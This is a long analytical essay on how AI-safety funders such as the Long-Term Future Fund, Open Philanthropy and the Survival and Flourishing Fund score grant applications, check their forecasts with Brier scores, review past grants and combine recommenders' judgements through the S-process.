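| $1 million | Above 2.9 | A researcher with a machine learning PhD develops a new way to use language models for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network ($120,000) |
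| $5 million | 2.5 | A gifted master's graduate works with a senior researcher on safety evaluations for nine months ($75,000) |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | A computer science PhD graduate, whose earlier grant to learn AI safety produced little, moves into agent foundations ($85,000) |
| $10 million | Below 2.0 | A PhD student presents an alignment paper at a prestigious conference, though the managers do not think the research has much impact ($2,000) |

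With the bar at 2.9, the fund would have accepted the interpretability project and refused the last two. It might have accepted or refused the master's graduate.

The applicants differ at least as much as their topics do. The applicant in the fourth row had achieved little with an earlier grant, which is reason enough for a low score on any topic, so the score doesn't show that the managers disliked conceptual research.

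Zhang described a common kind of borderline applicant as a student or recent graduate of a leading university who wants to do independent research. The fund's managers are not excited about the project, though the applicant may have a mentor who is. The applicant shows interest and above-average ability, but nothing exceptional. Zhang thought the typical application of this kind scored a little below 2.5. Evidence of unusual talent or dedication would raise the score, and evidence of deceit or recklessness would lower it.

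Another manager said the main benefit of many such grants was the chance that the applicant would turn out to be surprisingly good at alignment research. In these cases, the proposal therefore matters largely as evidence about the applicant. Zhang and Parikh advised against imitating the highest-scoring projects because they did not expect this to help.

In November 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund published nine more fictionalised applications that it had narrowly accepted or rejected. One researcher wanted $60,000 for six months to study how a language model's sense of time might help it deceive people. Another, who had a full-time job, wanted $6,000 to spend weekends replacing parts of a language model with readable Python programs. A group of three wanted $65,000 to build a test of whether language models pursue goals, and a doctoral student wanted $175,000 for three years of work on predicting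 how AI systems behave.

All of these applicants had published research, which makes them look stronger than Zhang's typical borderline case from 2023. The bar may have risen, or the applicants may have improved, but fictionalised examples are not enough to tell which. One reader complained that the fund did not reveal which of the nine it had accepted, and the descriptions give little basis for guessing.

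### One manager and the chair

In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), Asya Bergal, the fund's outgoing chair, reports that it made 34 grants from 211 applications in 2020, and 263 from 878 in the year to March 2023. The acceptance rate almost doubled, from 16% to 30%, while the managers had less time for each application. The fund had been much shorter of money in 2020, so the higher rate does not prove that the managers had become careless.

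Half of the applicants between January 2022 and April 2023 had an answer within 29 days, but the average over the fund's whole history was 54 days because some people waited very long. The fund promised on its website to answer within eight weeks.

Bergal thought the fund was badly set up to handle so many applications. The managers worked on it 3 to 10 hours a week alongside their main jobs. At her urging, the fund had replaced its three application rounds a year with applications accepted at any time. This brought in projects other funders missed, but gave the managers a separate deadline for every applicant. In November 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, whose founder had been a major donor to the same causes. More people then applied to the fund, and there was less money for them.

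Most applications had only one evaluator, though Bergal, as chair, also reviewed them. Habryka confirmed this a month later and added that the managers had hardly had time to discuss grants, so they had few chances to discover disagreements. Someone else answering questions in the same session said applications usually had two or three evaluators, and more for large or borderline grants. Both accounts may be right if the higher figure includes the chair, or temporary managers who had just joined.

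So for many applications the "average score" was one person's score. With a bar of 2.9, the proposal that three managers would rate 4, 3 and 1 fails on the average. If only one of them scores it, it passes with either of the first two and fails with the third, so the result depends on who receives the application.

A second reader would also reduce the effect of random errors. Suppose a proposal deserves a score of 2.4 and a manager's score typically misses the right value by about one point (a standard deviation of 1). A single manager will score it above 2.9 about 31% of the time, while the average of three independent managers' scores will be above 2.9 about 19% of the time. The chance of wrongly refusing a proposal that deserves 3.4 falls by the same amount.

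The fund sent difficult cases to more people, but that helps only if the first reader notices that the case is difficult. A manager who would give a proposal 1 thinks it is clearly below the bar, and may never learn that a colleague would have given it 4. The chair's check offered some protection. Bergal said that when she could not tell how far to trust an evaluator's summary, she felt compelled to read the full application herself. But this took time, and she was already delaying decisions.

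### Projects that others have refused

Zhang warned that new donors to the fund's causes faced a form of adverse selection. Several funders may already have refused a promising project that still needs money, for reasons the donor cannot see.

An academic once asked the fund to support a seemingly new approach to preventing extinction-level catastrophes, in a field none of the managers knew. Zhang found a scientist in a neighbouring field, who told him the approach was common there. Some other applicants had produced nothing with an earlier grant, and there was credible evidence that others had plagiarised or faked data. Some private donors told one manager that they had paid for projects because they were confident the fund would fund them. The fund had already rejected several of these projects.

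Suppose 100 projects look equally good on paper, but 20 have a hidden problem. An established fund finds all 20 problems and has enough money for 60 of the 80 sound projects. Of the 40 projects left for a new donor, half have a hidden problem. If the fund can afford only 20 of the sound projects, 80 are left, and a quarter of those have a hidden problem. A refusal is therefore weaker evidence of a hidden problem when the fund is short of money, as it was in August 2023. Zhang said that the fund usually refused projects because it did not expect the results to justify the cost, and that donors should not assume the worst about a refused project.

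Zhang also included a case in which he was investigating possible problems in an applicant's past when another funder paid for the project, apparently without the same checks. He later became reasonably sure that none of his worries had come true.

A new donor cannot look up why the fund refused an applicant. Zhang thought that publishing the reasons would discourage good applicants, expose private information and encourage other funders to copy highly subjective decisions. Applicants themselves rarely received detailed reasons. Zhang would have liked to give more feedback, but he named eight tasks he considered more important, including making decisions faster and assigning more evaluators to each application.

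The blogger Scott Alexander suggested a private channel where grantmakers could ask each other about applicants. Parikh said the fund and one team at Open Philanthropy had already been sharing information fairly systematically for about a year, but that data protection made this difficult for most applications. Chen was less keen, because each enquiry delays a decision. Manifund had consulted other funders about 2 of its first 20 or so grants. Another commenter objected that damaging judgements would spread among funders without the applicant's knowledge, and thought a grantmaker should usually make an accusation publicly or drop it.

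Zhang replied that he would tell another funder about evidence of dishonesty, or an expert's opinion that a supposedly new method was standard. He would not pass on that a proposal had missed the fund's bar, or his opinion of research that the other funder could read for itself. This rule is sensible because a funder who learns that a method is standard can still decide that the project is worth paying for, whereas one who learns only that it scored 1.8 may copy the refusal and any mistake behind it. But the rule does not resolve the complaint about fairness, because an applicant accused of dishonesty may still not know that there is an accusation to answer.

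### Known applicants

Rebecca Kagan, a former manager, made a more basic criticism in reply to Bergal. She said managers with little time relied on their own networks and other people's impressions of applicants, so people they already knew of were much more likely to get money. Effective altruists and members of the closely related rationalist community found it easy to get funded, but promising outsiders did not. She thought lack of time also led the fund to favour individuals, because new organisations with large budgets take longer to evaluate. Kagan had left for other reasons, but did not return because she had become sceptical of a system that moved money "primarily within existing social circles with relatively little supervision".

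The fund's own figures are consistent with part of this. In a rough breakdown of about 200 applications, 50–60% of applicants had heard of the fund through the effective altruism community and fewer than 5% through an online search, so much of the narrowness arose before any manager scored an application. Zhang similarly said that the fund received few relevant applications from developing countries. But these figures do not show whether a stranger had a worse chance than an equally good applicant whom the managers knew. Testing that would require comparing the two groups' acceptance rates, adjusted for the quality of their applications.

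Kagan wanted the fund to hire managers with more time and less expertise. Bergal was doubtful because, in her experience, weaker evaluators sometimes rejected excellent projects or missed a serious drawback, and she ended up redoing their work. Parikh said that the fund had tried junior managers with mixed success, and that experienced managers sometimes saw harm in a grant that others thought was merely borderline. In these replies, neither Bergal nor Parikh disputed Kagan's account of who got the money.

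A fund with so little time would struggle to give up its networks. Zhang's checks worked because he could find someone who knew the field or the applicant. Strangers are at a disadvantage because nobody can vouch for their ability or rule out the problems that the managers fear. More time per application would help with both, because the managers could read a stranger's work and call people they did not already know.

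### Closure and a full-time successor

The fund had specialised in grants to individuals, but by August 2025, after a pause in grantmaking, it was giving priority to registered charities in the United States and the United Kingdom. EA Funds' *Evaluation Process Update* described this change and warned all other applicants, including individuals, to expect delays. EA Funds had become part of the Centre for Effective Altruism that summer. The fund's managers still chose the grants, subject to the centre's legal review.

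The managers closed the fund in August 2026. Writing personally in *Closing the LTFF*, one of them explained that other funders now ran large programmes for the same kinds of work and that he and his colleagues had better uses for their time. They kept control of about three-quarters of the remaining money, some $2.8 million, for existing applicants and other projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons. They also transferred almost all applications there, provided the applicants had given permission. A commenter pointed out that in such a small field, many recipients would probably be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

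The other quarter, about $0.9 million, went to the Transformative AI Fund. This successor also accepts applications at any time, but EA Funds has put a full-time manager, Lowe Lundin, in charge and is hiring a second person to work with him. The fund promises quarterly reports on what it funds and why, but has not yet committed to a response time or published a scoring rule.

This is close to what Kagan asked for in 2023, but the departing manager doubted that full-time grantmaking suits people who need to notice important ideas that others have overlooked, because he thought full-time grantmakers spend too little time building organisations and doing technical work. He may be right about rare, unusual projects. But a grantmaker with more time seems likely to do better on the ordinary borderline application, which had one part-time reader and a hurried chair.

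Giving What We Can, which advises people on where to donate, evaluated the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023 and decided to rely on it for its recommendations. On its *Effective Altruism Funds* page, Giving What We Can declines to extend that conclusion to the successor fund's new team, and plans to evaluate the new fund's grants in early 2027.

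## Checking grantmakers' forecasts against results

A departing manager of the Long-Term Future Fund explained that the new team did not inherit the fund's name because its track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and he wanted donors to judge the new team on its own record. Donors need more than a list of grants to assess a team's judgement. A grantmaker can start building a more useful record by writing down what a project is likely to achieve before it begins, and later checking what it achieved.

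### How investigators write and score predictions

According to Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts*, the funder began recording numerical predictions in early 2016, the year of its first grant to MIRI. Investigators who recommend a grant can record predictions in an optional section of the write-up. Each prediction has a probability, a date, and a statement that will turn out true or false. One investigator gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by January 2018. Another gave a 75% chance that a trusted expert would think the grantee's work "very good" after two years.

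The investigator who wrote a prediction usually also scores it, either when the grant comes up for renewal or after the prediction's date has passed. Open Philanthropy scored predictions so that it could at least learn whether the things its staff expected had happened, even though it might never learn whether a grant made the world safer.

Javier Prieto's *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (2022) analysed 2,850 predictions made up to March 2022 across all of Open Philanthropy's cause areas. It gives no separate score for AI grants. Of the 1,345 predictions that were due, investigators had scored 743, marking 382 true and 361 false. They had set aside another 115, for example because the wording was vague or checking would take too long. The other 487 were overdue, mainly because investigators often wait for a grant renewal before scoring.

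The results therefore cover only 55% of the predictions that were due. The unscored predictions may be more or less accurate than the scored ones, and a funder could find out with little effort by having someone score a random sample of them.

### Calibration and the Brier score

An investigator is well calibrated if about 70% of the things she calls 70% likely happen, and so on for every other probability. Her forecasts also need resolution, which means giving higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. If half of all milestones succeed, an investigator who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are useless for choosing between grants.

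The Brier score reflects both:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of predictions, pᵢ is the probability stated for prediction i, and yᵢ is 1 if it came true and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. A forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Suppose an investigator makes ten predictions at 90% and seven come true. Each true one adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each false one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 2.5, so her average score is 0.25, the same as if she had said 50% every time. If she had said 70% each time, she would have scored a better 0.21. But ten predictions are too few to show that she is overconfident, because a perfectly calibrated investigator would get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time.

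Statisticians split the score into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + base-rate uncertainty

To calculate them, they group the predictions by stated probability. If group k contains nₖ predictions made at probability pₖ, a share fₖ of them come true, and b is the share of all predictions that come true, then:

- miscalibration = Σ (nₖ/n)(pₖ − fₖ)², the average squared gap between what the investigator said and what happened
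- resolution = Σ (nₖ/n)(fₖ − b)², which grows as the groups differ more from the overall average
- base-rate uncertainty = b(1 − b), which is largest, at 0.25, when half of all predictions come true

The example has only one group. Miscalibration is (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04, resolution is 0, and base-rate uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the score is again 0.25. Someone who always says 50% gets the same score because she also misses the true rate of 70% by 20 percentage points, in the other direction.

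When a forecaster has made only a few predictions, one unexpected result can dominate their score. Before the 2016 reviews of MIRI's papers, Soares gave three of them a 20%, 8% and 10% chance of a good outside review, and only the last got one. His Brier score is 0.285, which is worse than if he had forecast 50% each time, and almost all of it comes from the paper that got the good review.

### What 743 predictions showed

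Open Philanthropy's overall score was 0.217. In *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, slides for a June 2022 workshop, Prieto splits this into 0.004 for miscalibration, minus 0.037 for resolution, plus 0.250 for base-rate uncertainty. So the stated probabilities were close to the actual frequencies on average, but resolution was only 15% of its possible maximum.

The last column below gives percentages calculated from Prieto's published counts. Each range includes its upper limit, so a prediction made at exactly 90% belongs in the 80–90% row.

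| Stated probability | Predictions scored | Came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| Above 90% | 8 | 63% |

Prieto's clearest finding was overconfidence in predictions above 90%. It rests on only eight predictions, of which five came true. If each had a 95% chance of coming true, five or fewer would do so less than 1% of the time, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. But this calculation assumes the eight were independent, and some may have concerned the same grant.

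The middle of the table matters more for grant decisions. For predictions between 50% and 80%, the share that came true rises only from 64% to 69%, and these three rows contain 44% of all predictions. An investigator who said 75% was hardly more likely to be right than one who said 55%. If a project is worth funding at a 75% chance of success but not at 55%, a forecast of this quality cannot determine whether to fund it.

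A reader commenting on Open Philanthropy's post of the study suggested that small errors in several rows added up to general overconfidence. Prieto then fitted a straight line to the results. A well-calibrated forecaster's line has a slope of 1. The 95% confidence interval for Open Philanthropy's slope ran from 0.77 to just under 1, which narrowly supports the reader's suggestion.

The forecasts may have had low resolution simply because investigators made most of them in seconds or minutes. Prieto's colleague Luke Muehlhauser thought people could become well calibrated by reflecting on the limits of their knowledge, but that resolution required researching each question. Open Philanthropy had also worked with developers on a game to train its staff in calibration. Prieto was unsure that better resolution would be worth the investigators' time. It probably would be for a grant near the funding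 bar.

For comparison, untrained first-year participants in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, scored 0.21, and users of the forecasting site Metaculus averaged 0.150 as a group. Both groups answered different questions from Open Philanthropy's staff and could update their answers, so these scores do not show that the staff were worse forecasters.

Three-quarters of the focus areas scored better than 0.25, the score investigators would have received by saying 50% every time. The rest did no better than that, and AI could be in either group. Coefficient Giving says its grantmakers still often make predictions about their grants, but it does not appear to have published newer results or any for AI alone. In 2019, it commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that 69 of the 111 questions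 had answers by June 2023. Someone could predict the pace of AI progress well and still choose poor alignment projects.

Predictions about the distant future were about as accurate as those about the next year or two, but only 13% of the predictions were about events four or more years away, and Prieto suspected that investigators avoided long-range questions that seemed hopeless. An investigator may be able to predict whether an institute will have ten staff in five years without knowing whether its research will work on the AI systems of that time. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) learned little from old forecasts of ten years or more, partly because many were too vague to check.

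GiveWell, which recommends grants to global health charities, found a similar pattern in a field with far better data. Its *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 198 forecasts with known results, out of 660 made between 2021 and 2023. GiveWell's researchers somewhat underestimated the chances of unlikely events and somewhat overestimated the chances of likely ones. Events they gave a 10–20% chance had an average forecast of 17% and happened 25% of the time, almost the same as in Open Philanthropy's table.

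GiveWell also found that it and its grantees were often too optimistic about how long things would take. These delays also held up the scoring of forecasts. In 2022, GiveWell gave a 60% chance that its estimate of a water programme's cost-effectiveness would reach a certain level by April 2023, but by then it lacked the data to update the estimate.

### Investigators who mark their own work

Investigators chose which predictions to make and usually scored them, so they could choose easy questions or score doubtful cases in their own favour, perhaps without noticing. In his slides, Prieto said he was "very scared" of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. Only 52 of the 743 predictions were at 10% or below or above 90%, which suggests that investigators did not often pick easy questions, since those would have put many predictions near 0%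 or 100%. It is harder to rule out that they scored doubtful cases generously.

Only 2% of predictions described a bad outcome, Prieto wrote in the comments on Open Philanthropy's post, even though the form encouraged investigators to look through their write-ups for worries as well as expectations. This is a serious gap for alignment grants, because some could do harm and an investigator could have a good Brier score without ever trying to predict it.

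A colleague could read the write-up and choose the questions instead. Open Philanthropy was trying this in 2022, but Prieto doubted that it would scale. The colleague needs to know a lot about the grant, and the investigator has little time to explain it. Bringing in outsiders would also raise confidentiality problems, and they might annoy grantees by asking for too much information.

Prieto also pointed out that the probability of an event has nothing to do with its importance, a problem that would remain even if scoring were honest and independent. A prediction that a grantee will hire two postdocs counts as much towards the score as a prediction about the result the grant was meant to produce.

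### An outsider looks up 23 grants

An outside reviewer has no reason to flatter the grantmaker, but usually knows less about the projects. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), the researcher Nuño Sempere rated 23 grants from two of the Long-Term Future Fund's early rounds, after the recipients had at least two years to produce results. He searched for each grant on Google, the EA Forum and LessWrong, a site where many alignment researchers publish, and compared what he found with the grant's purpose. He left out five other grants because of possible conflicts of interest.

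| Sempere's rating | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Of the 23 grants, six did better than expected, five met expectations, six did worse, and six had unknown outcomes. The fund's expectations look about right if the unknown grants resemble the rest, but if all six failed, 12 of the 23 fell short. The unknown grants also received 36% of the money. Sempere at first assumed that grants had failed if he found no results, but when he followed up some of them, he learned that a few recipients had done work that was unpublished or hard to find.

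The ratings also depend on what "expected" means. If a fund gives a project a 5% chance of a great success and it produces nothing, the project has failed, even though in one sense it went as expected. The categories also don't measure how much good a success did, which matters most to a fund that relies on rare successes. Sempere rated the grant to Robert Miles as more successful than expected because the average audience for his AI safety videos had risen from about 20,000 to 107,000. He added that the real question was whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change in society, which he could not answer.

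Grantees who already had experience with the work they proposed seemed to do significantly better. This supports funders' heavy reliance on applicants' track records, though one person's ratings of 23 grants are weak evidence. Readers also could not check most of the ratings, because Sempere kept all but two of the individual assessments private so that any mistakes he had made would not hurt people.

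Few others have tried. In *Review of Past Grants*, a forum discussion of a $100,000 grant for a video game about AI safety, a commenter who had looked into this in 2022 said that EA Funds had made hundreds of grants without publishing any assessment of the results. Grantees sent in progress reports every six months, which could have been used for an assessment. The fund manager who was the game's main evaluator called the grant bad in retrospect because its creator seemed to have done little with it, but said that most early projects of this kind fail.

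Another commenter proposed spending 2% of the fund's money on an outside evaluator. At $1 million of grants a year, that would provide $60,000 to review three years' work. The price seems reasonable, because a funder that discovered even one kind of grant that rarely works could save more than that in a year. But the results come slowly, and by the time they arrive, other people may be choosing the grants. Sempere warned in 2021 that the fund had changed a good deal since 2018.

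### Projects that succeed without reducing the risk

GiveWell now checks its predictions and also, about two to three years after a grant, re-estimates how much good the money did. Its *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) describes two of these reviews, which show that milestones can be a poor measure of impact.

One GiveWell grant gave Helen Keller Intl $7.5 million to expand a vitamin A programme for young children into five more Nigerian states. Surveys after the charity arrived showed that many children were getting the supplements, although GiveWell had some doubts about how the charity had conducted the surveys. An investigator who had predicted high coverage would probably have scored well. But new data suggested that vitamin A deficiency was less common than GiveWell had assumed, and that more children would have received supplements without the programme. GiveWell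 now estimates that the money spent in the first two years will prevent about 450 deaths, down from its original projection of 2,200.

The other review, by contrast, nearly doubled GiveWell's estimate of the deaths prevented by its $17 million grant to New Incentives, from 4,300 to 7,900. New Incentives pays carers small sums to have their children vaccinated. The cost per child had turned out to be about $20 instead of $40.

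An alignment project depends on assumptions that matter as much as GiveWell's assumption about the deficiency rate in Nigeria. The invented pair's deception probes, for example, must still work on future models. GiveWell could correct its assumption with new health data, but nobody can test the probes on models that do not exist yet.

The effects of even finished work are hard to measure. Commenters in *Review of Past Grants* argued about the effects of an earlier game, in which the player is an AI that turns everything into paperclips. The game had more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days. One commenter knew of nobody who had gone into AI safety because of it, while another knew several people who had discovered safety ideas through it. A survey could have settled part of the disagreement.

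A funder can check more of a project's theory of impact than whether it produces a paper. For a project that develops probes, an investigator could predict whether another team will reproduce the result, whether the probes will still work on the next generation of models, and whether any AI company will use them within three years. These predictions are harder to make and take longer to score than predictions about hiring, but the funder would learn something about the value of the research if one proved wrong.

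GiveWell took a long time to reach this point despite its better data. It published its first lookbacks in 2025, and within two weeks corrected an error that had made New Incentives look much less effective than it was. In *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), a GiveWell speaker admits that the organization had not always done such reviews as well as it would have liked. The reviews now affect its decisions. According to GiveWell's *May 2026 Updates* (2026), a 2021 grant to Fortify Health, which works on fortified flour, had done far better than estimated, and GiveWell renewed its support with $10 million over two years.

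### The projects that nobody followed

All these reviews cover only funded projects. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report that the Long-Term Future Fund paid out 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023 and accepted 37% of applications, which implies roughly 550 rejections. If some of the rejected projects would have been excellent, the fund's record would not show it.

A funder can raise its success rate by being too cautious. Suppose 100 projects apply, and 30 of them would succeed if funded. One funder supports 20 projects, of which 15 succeed. Another supports 40, of which 24 succeed. The first funder has the higher success rate, 75% against 60%, but it missed 15 projects that would have succeeded, while the second missed only six. If a success is worth much more than a few failed grants cost, the second funder did better despite its lower success rate.

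A funder could count its wrongful refusals by contacting refused applicants after two years, or by searching for their work as Sempere did for grantees. Applicants who found money elsewhere are the most informative because their projects went ahead, but they are also likely to be better than the average refused applicant, since another funder chose them. Applicants who gave up provide little evidence about whether their projects would have worked.

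The Long-Term Future Fund's closure offers a chance to check some of its rejections against results. According to its farewell post, its managers may pass promising applications to the Transformative AI Fund, including ones they have decided not to fund. If the new fund supports some of these rejected projects, an evaluator could later see whether rejecting them was a mistake. Outsiders cannot do the same with the borderline cases in the Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary* because the managers fictionalised them, but the managers know who the real applicants were.

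A lottery near the funding bar would give cleaner evidence of a grant's effect. The funder would support every proposal clearly above the bar, reject every one clearly below it, and choose at random among the rest. Any systematic difference between the later work of the lottery's winners and losers would then come from the grant. The funder would lose little by its own standards, because it rated the projects in the lottery about equally.

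Some science funders use a lottery to choose among proposals that reviewers rate about equally. It is unclear whether any alignment funder has done this, or has systematically tracked the applicants it rejected.

The lottery would need many applicants. Suppose a fund draws lots among 100 borderline researchers and supports 50, and that a grant doubles the chance that a researcher is still working on alignment two years later, from 15% to 30%. A trial of this size would produce a statistically significant result less than half the time. A fund that makes hundreds of small grants could repeat the lottery until the answer was clear, but one that makes a few very large grants could not.

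A lottery near the bar also gives the funder no information about projects it scored far below the bar, where its worst mistakes may be. To learn about those, it would have to fund a few of them at random, though it expects most to fail. Some projects that lose any lottery would also get money from another funder. That would narrow the gap in results between winners and losers, and the funder would learn that its own grants were partly replaceable.

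## The Survival and Flourishing Fund: combining many recommenders' judgements

At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, each evaluator, called a recommender, directs a share of the money. The other recommenders can argue against her choices but cannot block them, even if they think a project is worthless. The Long-Term Future Fund, by contrast, averaged its managers' scores, so one strong opponent could block a project that two colleagues strongly supported.

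Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, developed the S-process with Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*. The S stands for simulation. Tallinn provides the money, and twelve recommenders advised him in 2025, including Nate Soares of MIRI, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and three people who remained anonymous. The group changes each round, but Mowshowitz and two others had also served in 2024, according to the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

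### From curves to grants

The recommenders begin by reading applications and declaring conflicts of interest. A recommender with a conflict can answer questions about the organisation but cannot give it money. The others investigate the applicants that interest them and discuss them over several meetings.

Each recommender then draws a curve for each project, showing how much good the next dollar would do after the project has received a given amount. She chooses the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the shape of the line in between. She can revise her curves until the end of the last meeting. Her values matter only relative to one another, so doubling them all would not change the result.

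The software simulates spending the money in small steps, giving each one to the project whose next dollar the recommender values most. Suppose one recommender has $200,000 to divide between two projects. If A has already received a dollars and B has received b dollars, she values the next dollar like this:

- A: 1.0 × (1 − a/300,000)
- B: 0.6 × (1 − b/300,000)

The first $120,000 goes to A, because until then A's next dollar is worth more than 0.6. The software splits the other $80,000 so that both values fall together, giving $30,000 to A and $50,000 to B. A ends with $150,000 and B with $50,000, and the next dollar to either is worth 0.5.

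The process can also include an option to save money for a later round, which works like a funding bar. If the recommender values a saved dollar at 0.55, A gets $135,000, B gets $25,000, and $40,000 is saved.

In this example, a second recommender agrees with the first about B but thinks A is worthless. She values a third project, C, exactly as the first recommender values A, while the first thinks C is worthless. If each directs $100,000, the first spends everything on A and the second spends everything on C, because even after $100,000 each values the next dollar to her favourite at 0.67, more than the first dollar to B. B gets nothing, although it is the only project they both want to fund.

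| How the $200,000 is divided | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First recommender alone | $150,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| Two recommenders, $100,000 each | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| $150,000 for the first, $50,000 for the second | $131,250 | $18,750 | $50,000 |
| One curve per project, averaged from both | $53,000 | $94,000 | $53,000 |

Averaging the two recommenders' curves reverses the order and puts B first.

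Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders to decide how much money each one directs. If his curve for the first recommender matches her curve for A, and his curve for the second matches her curve for B, they get $150,000 and $50,000, as in the third row. He can also adjust the final amounts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reported that in one earlier round he gave money to MIT beyond what the process recommended.

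Tallinn's choices seem to matter a great deal. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund divided its recommenders into three tracks. The three people in the Freedom Track, which looks for ways to prevent AI from concentrating power, directed $13.99 million, or about $4.7 million each. The three in the Fairness Track, which focuses on using AI to help disadvantaged people, directed $0.6 million each. The six in the Main Track averaged $2.5 million. The fund had expected to spend $2–4 million through each of the smaller tracks. It doesn't explain the difference, but Tallinn's curves and final adjustments are likely causes. The Fairness recommenders may also have found less that they wanted to fund.

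Because the curves describe what each project could do with more money, the fund can calculate how it would distribute a larger budget. It reran the 2025 simulation and found that METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, would have received another $220,000 if the budget had been $5 million larger, and another $1.21 million if it had been $15 million larger. A scoring system that only approves or rejects projects could not give other donors this information.

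### One enthusiast is enough

The Survival and Flourishing Fund says it designed the S-process to favour projects that excite at least one recommender over projects that excite everyone. A recommender who thinks a project is harmful can try to persuade her colleagues, but she cannot use her own curve to take money away from it. In 2025, Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, received a recommendation of $667,000 even though at least two recommenders publicly disendorsed the grant.

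This is a reasonable way to find unusual projects. Suppose an excellent but strange proposal has a 20% chance of exciting any one recommender. If twelve recommenders judge independently, there is a 93% chance (1 − 0.8^12) that at least one is excited, but less than a 1% chance that a majority are. In 2017, Open Philanthropy had to decide how much one champion of MIRI should count against many lukewarm reviewers. Under the S-process, the rules favour the champion from the start.

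The same arithmetic applies to bad projects. If a harmful proposal has only a 5% chance of exciting each recommender, there is a 46% chance that at least one will support it. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse: when many people can each act alone, the one who acts is often the one who has misjudged the situation. The recommenders should catch some of these mistakes in discussion before they finalize their curves, but they may also talk an enthusiast out of supporting an excellent project.

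The fund gives some weight to broad support by adding a simulated recommender whose curves average everyone else's. This simulated recommender directed $3.58 million in 2025, about a tenth of the total. The table shows where five organisations' money came from.

| Organisation | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
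| PIBBSS, which supports alignment researchers | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,014,000 |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity group | $754,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $754,000 |
| FAR AI, an AI safety research group | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 | $919,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 | $756,000 |

FAR AI was in B's position. It received small or moderate sums from each track, but almost three-quarters of its money came from the simulated average. MIRI and PIBBSS depended almost entirely on three people. Of the 88 recommendations the fund published, 30 got all their money from a single track.

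A zero in the table does not mean that a track's recommenders rejected the organisation. Once one recommender has funded most of what a project can use, the others see little value in giving it another dollar. Conflicts of interest can also reduce what a track gives. Soares and Malo Bourgon, who lead MIRI, were two of the six Main Track recommenders and presumably could not fund it, which may partly explain why that track gave it so little. The S-process handles such conflicts fairly well, because an organisation that loses one recommender's support needs only one other recommender to back it.

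### Little time and reasons to misstate values

Recommenders do this work alongside their other jobs. For its 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund requires them only to skim each eligible application, because their time is limited. If a recommender has 60 hours for 120 applications, she can spend half an hour on each, or skim most and study a few. She is likely to study those she already finds promising, and to rely on what she has heard about the applicants. One enthusiastic recommender among twelve can secure funding for a project that the others skimmed too quickly, but only if she studied it carefully.

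*SFF is very suboptimal*, a critique by a recommender, calls the application exceptionally long and says that the process takes five months from the deadline to a decision. The author thought the resulting grants were mediocre, and blamed this partly on real disagreements but largely on the structure of the process. One complaint was that recommenders pay too little attention to how soon an applicant will run out of money. The first dollar is worth much more to a group that would otherwise close in three months than to one with three years of savings. People in the field argued in 2026 about why some good organisations stay underfunded, and this inattention may be one reason.

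Recommenders can sometimes gain by misstating their values. Suppose two of them direct $100,000 each and both value A at 1.0. The first also values B at 0.6, and the second values C at 0.6. Neither sees any value in the other's second choice, and all the curves reach zero at $300,000. If both are honest, A gets about $138,000, while B and C get about $31,000 each. If the first pretends that A is worthless, all of her $100,000 goes to B and all of her colleague's goes to A, leaving C with nothing. By her true values, this is about 8% better than the honest result.

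She gains because her colleague is left to pay for the project they both want. But if both of them try this, A gets nothing, and each recommender ends up with less than half of what she would have got by being honest. The fund has some protection against this, because recommenders discuss their reasons and Tallinn can give less money to one who seems to be misstating her preferences. But a recommender who just keeps quiet about how much she likes A would be hard to catch.

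Applicants also have a reason to exaggerate how much money they can use. In the first example, suppose B persuades the recommender that it could use $600,000 instead of $300,000. The value of its next dollar then falls more slowly, and B receives about $62,000 instead of $50,000, even though its first dollar is worth no more than before. A careful recommender can bend the curve to correct for this, but only if she notices the exaggeration.

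The process also suits organisations better than individuals. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* praises the S-process as an efficient use of good judgement, but argues that many of the best opportunities per dollar are too small for it. A researcher working alone can apply only through a sponsoring charity and must complete the same application as an organisation seeking a million dollars.

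### Speculation grants

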